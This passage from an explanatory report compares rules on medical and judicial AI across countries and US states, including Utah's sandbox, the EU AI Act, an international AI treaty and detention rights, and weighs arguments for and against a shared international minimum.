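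A 2025 study of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that 70% of people thought AI needed regulation. This agreement doesn't help much in deciding where to set the limit, since Utah's sandbox and Illinois's ban on AI therapy are both forms of regulation.

### Strict about one decision, lenient about another

Broad labels for a country's approach to medical AI don't predict its particular limits well. Zhao calls the American approach "market-driven", the EU's "rule-driven" and Singapore's "agile", yet a US state banned AI therapy and the EU certified software that reports normal X-rays on its own.

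| Place | More room for AI | Less room for AI |
|---|---|---|
| China | Software recommends criminal sentences | A doctor must make the final diagnosis |
| India | The national health strategy favours innovation over precaution | Draft rules would ban risk scores in court |
| United Kingdom | Software may clear a mole | A person must sign the report on a normal X-ray |
| California | Some judges receive draft rulings from AI | Insurers may not let AI refuse care as unnecessary |

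India's health strategy, released in early 2026, deliberately departs from the caution of most AI ethics guidance, according to Chambers. The strategy came from the government, while the draft court rules came from judges. India has no single attitude to AI that could explain both.

American states differ as much as many nations do. Utah would consider an AI therapy company for a pilot, while Illinois could fine it. Virginia requires a person to be involved in every pretrial release decision, while Kentucky lets staff apply a formula. The differences are likely to grow. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on AI in healthcare in the first half of 2026, and 20 states enacted 29 of them, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services,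 ABC News reports. The State of Utah's slides include a long-term idea of giving AI something like a doctor's licence after FDA-evaluated training and a "digital residency" that the state monitors.

### One product, two sets of duties

An AuntMinnieEurope article describes a hypothetical case in which radiologists in Vienna and Dubai use the same software, which flags the same three chest CTs as urgent. Under the EU's AI Act, the Viennese hospital must keep the system's logs and assign competent people who can intervene. Dubai regulates health data and gives patients rights to privacy and to information about their care, but has no equivalent duties specific to AI. If the software misses a bleeding lung, the Dubai hospital may have no record of what the software showed the radiologist.

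For now, the difference is smaller than this example suggests. The AI Act's duties for medical devices don't apply yet, and many EU countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that will enforce them. But the Viennese patient already benefits from European device certification.

Different rules give companies a reason to operate where the rules are lenient, which critics call regulatory arbitrage. Doctronic is a mild example. Boyd told Fierce Healthcare that its trial would not be legal without the sandbox, and Marketplace reports that the company has since been in talks to enter Arizona and Wyoming. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that four companies now have pilots in Utah, but they have agreed to report monthly and the state can cancel their agreements. A company that wanted less supervision could offer a general chatbot that discusses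 medicines but never issues a prescription.

Strict rules can also drive out the companies that take them most seriously. After Illinois banned AI therapy, the maker of the therapy chatbot Ash blocked users there, the Associated Press reported in 2025. General-purpose chatbots remained available.

### When patients and evidence cross borders

A 2011 EU directive on cross-border care treats a remote consultation as happening in the country where the provider is established. A patient in a strict country can therefore receive care under a more lenient country's law without leaving home. American states, by contrast, usually apply the law of the place where the patient is.

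The same directive makes it hard for one EU country to introduce AI prescribing for the others. Pharmacies must generally honour prescriptions from other member states, but only if a member of a regulated health profession issued them. If Estonia let software prescribe alone, a pharmacy in Finland would not have to accept its prescriptions. Similarly, Utah's waiver can't oblige a pharmacist in Idaho to fill a prescription labelled as AI-generated.

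Evidence about a defendant can cross borders. The EU's AI Act exempts foreign authorities that use AI under law-enforcement agreements with EU countries, provided that they adequately protect fundamental rights. The act generally requires two people to confirm a face match made within the EU, but a foreign police force could pass on a match that only one person had checked. The European officer who received the suspect's name might not know how many people had checked the match.

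### What do international agreements settle?

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect and binds only the parties that ratify it. China and India did not take part in the negotiations.

The treaty requires governments to give people enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", if the system can significantly affect human rights. That wording covers decisions by a judge who relies on a risk score as well as decisions by software alone. Under such a rule, Eric Loomis would have had a stronger claim to learn how COMPAS weighed his answers. But the treaty doesn't require a person to approve each decision. Governments must consider whether to ban some uses, though they don't have to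 ban any particular one. They also have more freedom in how they deal with private companies than with public authorities.

The World Health Organization's guidance is not binding. In 2021 the WHO wrote in its ethics guidance that humans should remain in control of medical decisions, but it also recommended letting software replace human readers in tuberculosis screening. These positions are compatible only if people can stay in control by choosing and monitoring a system, without reading every image. Both Britain and the maker of ChestLink could cite the guidance, Britain to defend its signature rule and the company to oppose it.

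The International Medical Device Regulators Forum includes regulators from the US, the EU, China, Japan and the UK. In 2014 it proposed four risk categories for medical software, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output determines care. In January 2025 it published ten principles for machine-learning devices. One is that makers should assess how well the software and its users perform together, which matters because reviewers often miss errors. Members don't have to adopt these documents, and none of them specifies when a doctor must take part. They also apply only to devices, so they wouldn't cover Doctronic if its executives are right that it practises medicine.

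The firmest international minimum is a rule on detention in the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Anyone arrested on a criminal charge must be brought promptly before a judge or another officer with judicial power. The US and India have ratified the covenant, while China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The drafters had no reason to specify that the judge be human, but a system that jailed people until trial without a hearing would plainly break the rule.

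### Should countries share a minimum threshold?

The OECD argues that countries need compatible policies because fragmented ones lead them to pay for the same work twice and to use tools built on unrepresentative data. Policies are also fragmented within federal countries such as Germany, Australia and Canada, where states or provinces are responsible for healthcare.

Countries would benefit from pooling evidence even if they kept different limits. If 20 countries each ran a trial of 3,000 prescription renewals and found no serious errors, each could conclude only that the error rate was probably below 1 in 1,000. By pooling their 60,000 renewals, they could conclude that it was probably below about 1 in 20,000. Pooling works only if the countries test the same version of the software, define a serious error in the same way and have similar patients.

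Fairness is another argument for a shared minimum. A patient's chance of learning that software made a mistake shouldn't depend on whether they fell ill in Vienna or Dubai. Without a minimum, governments competing for investment may also be tempted to weaken protections.

The best argument for local variation is that the same software can be worth using in one place and not in another. An X-ray program that misses some tumours may help patients in a district with no radiologist but harm patients at a hospital that has several. Similarly, a risk score is less dangerous where a defendant has a lawyer and an independent judge than where the police run the whole process. A treaty that required only "a human decision" would treat both legal systems alike, and could help a government defend the police-run one.

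A shared minimum could also preserve a mistake. If a treaty required a doctor to approve every prescription, countries would have to keep that requirement even after good evidence showed that the doctors added more errors than they caught. Different limits let governments learn from each other, but only if they publish comparable results.

The case for a common threshold is much stronger for detention than for routine medicine, because wrongful imprisonment takes away the same freedom everywhere. Also, no country can fully test a system that recommends detention, since no one can observe what a detained person would have done if released. For prescriptions and scans, countries could share a duty to report serious errors and still disagree about when a doctor must approve the result. For example, if Utah's software renewed a drug that was damaging a patient's kidneys, regulators in Arizona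 and Wyoming should hear about it before they approve the same product.
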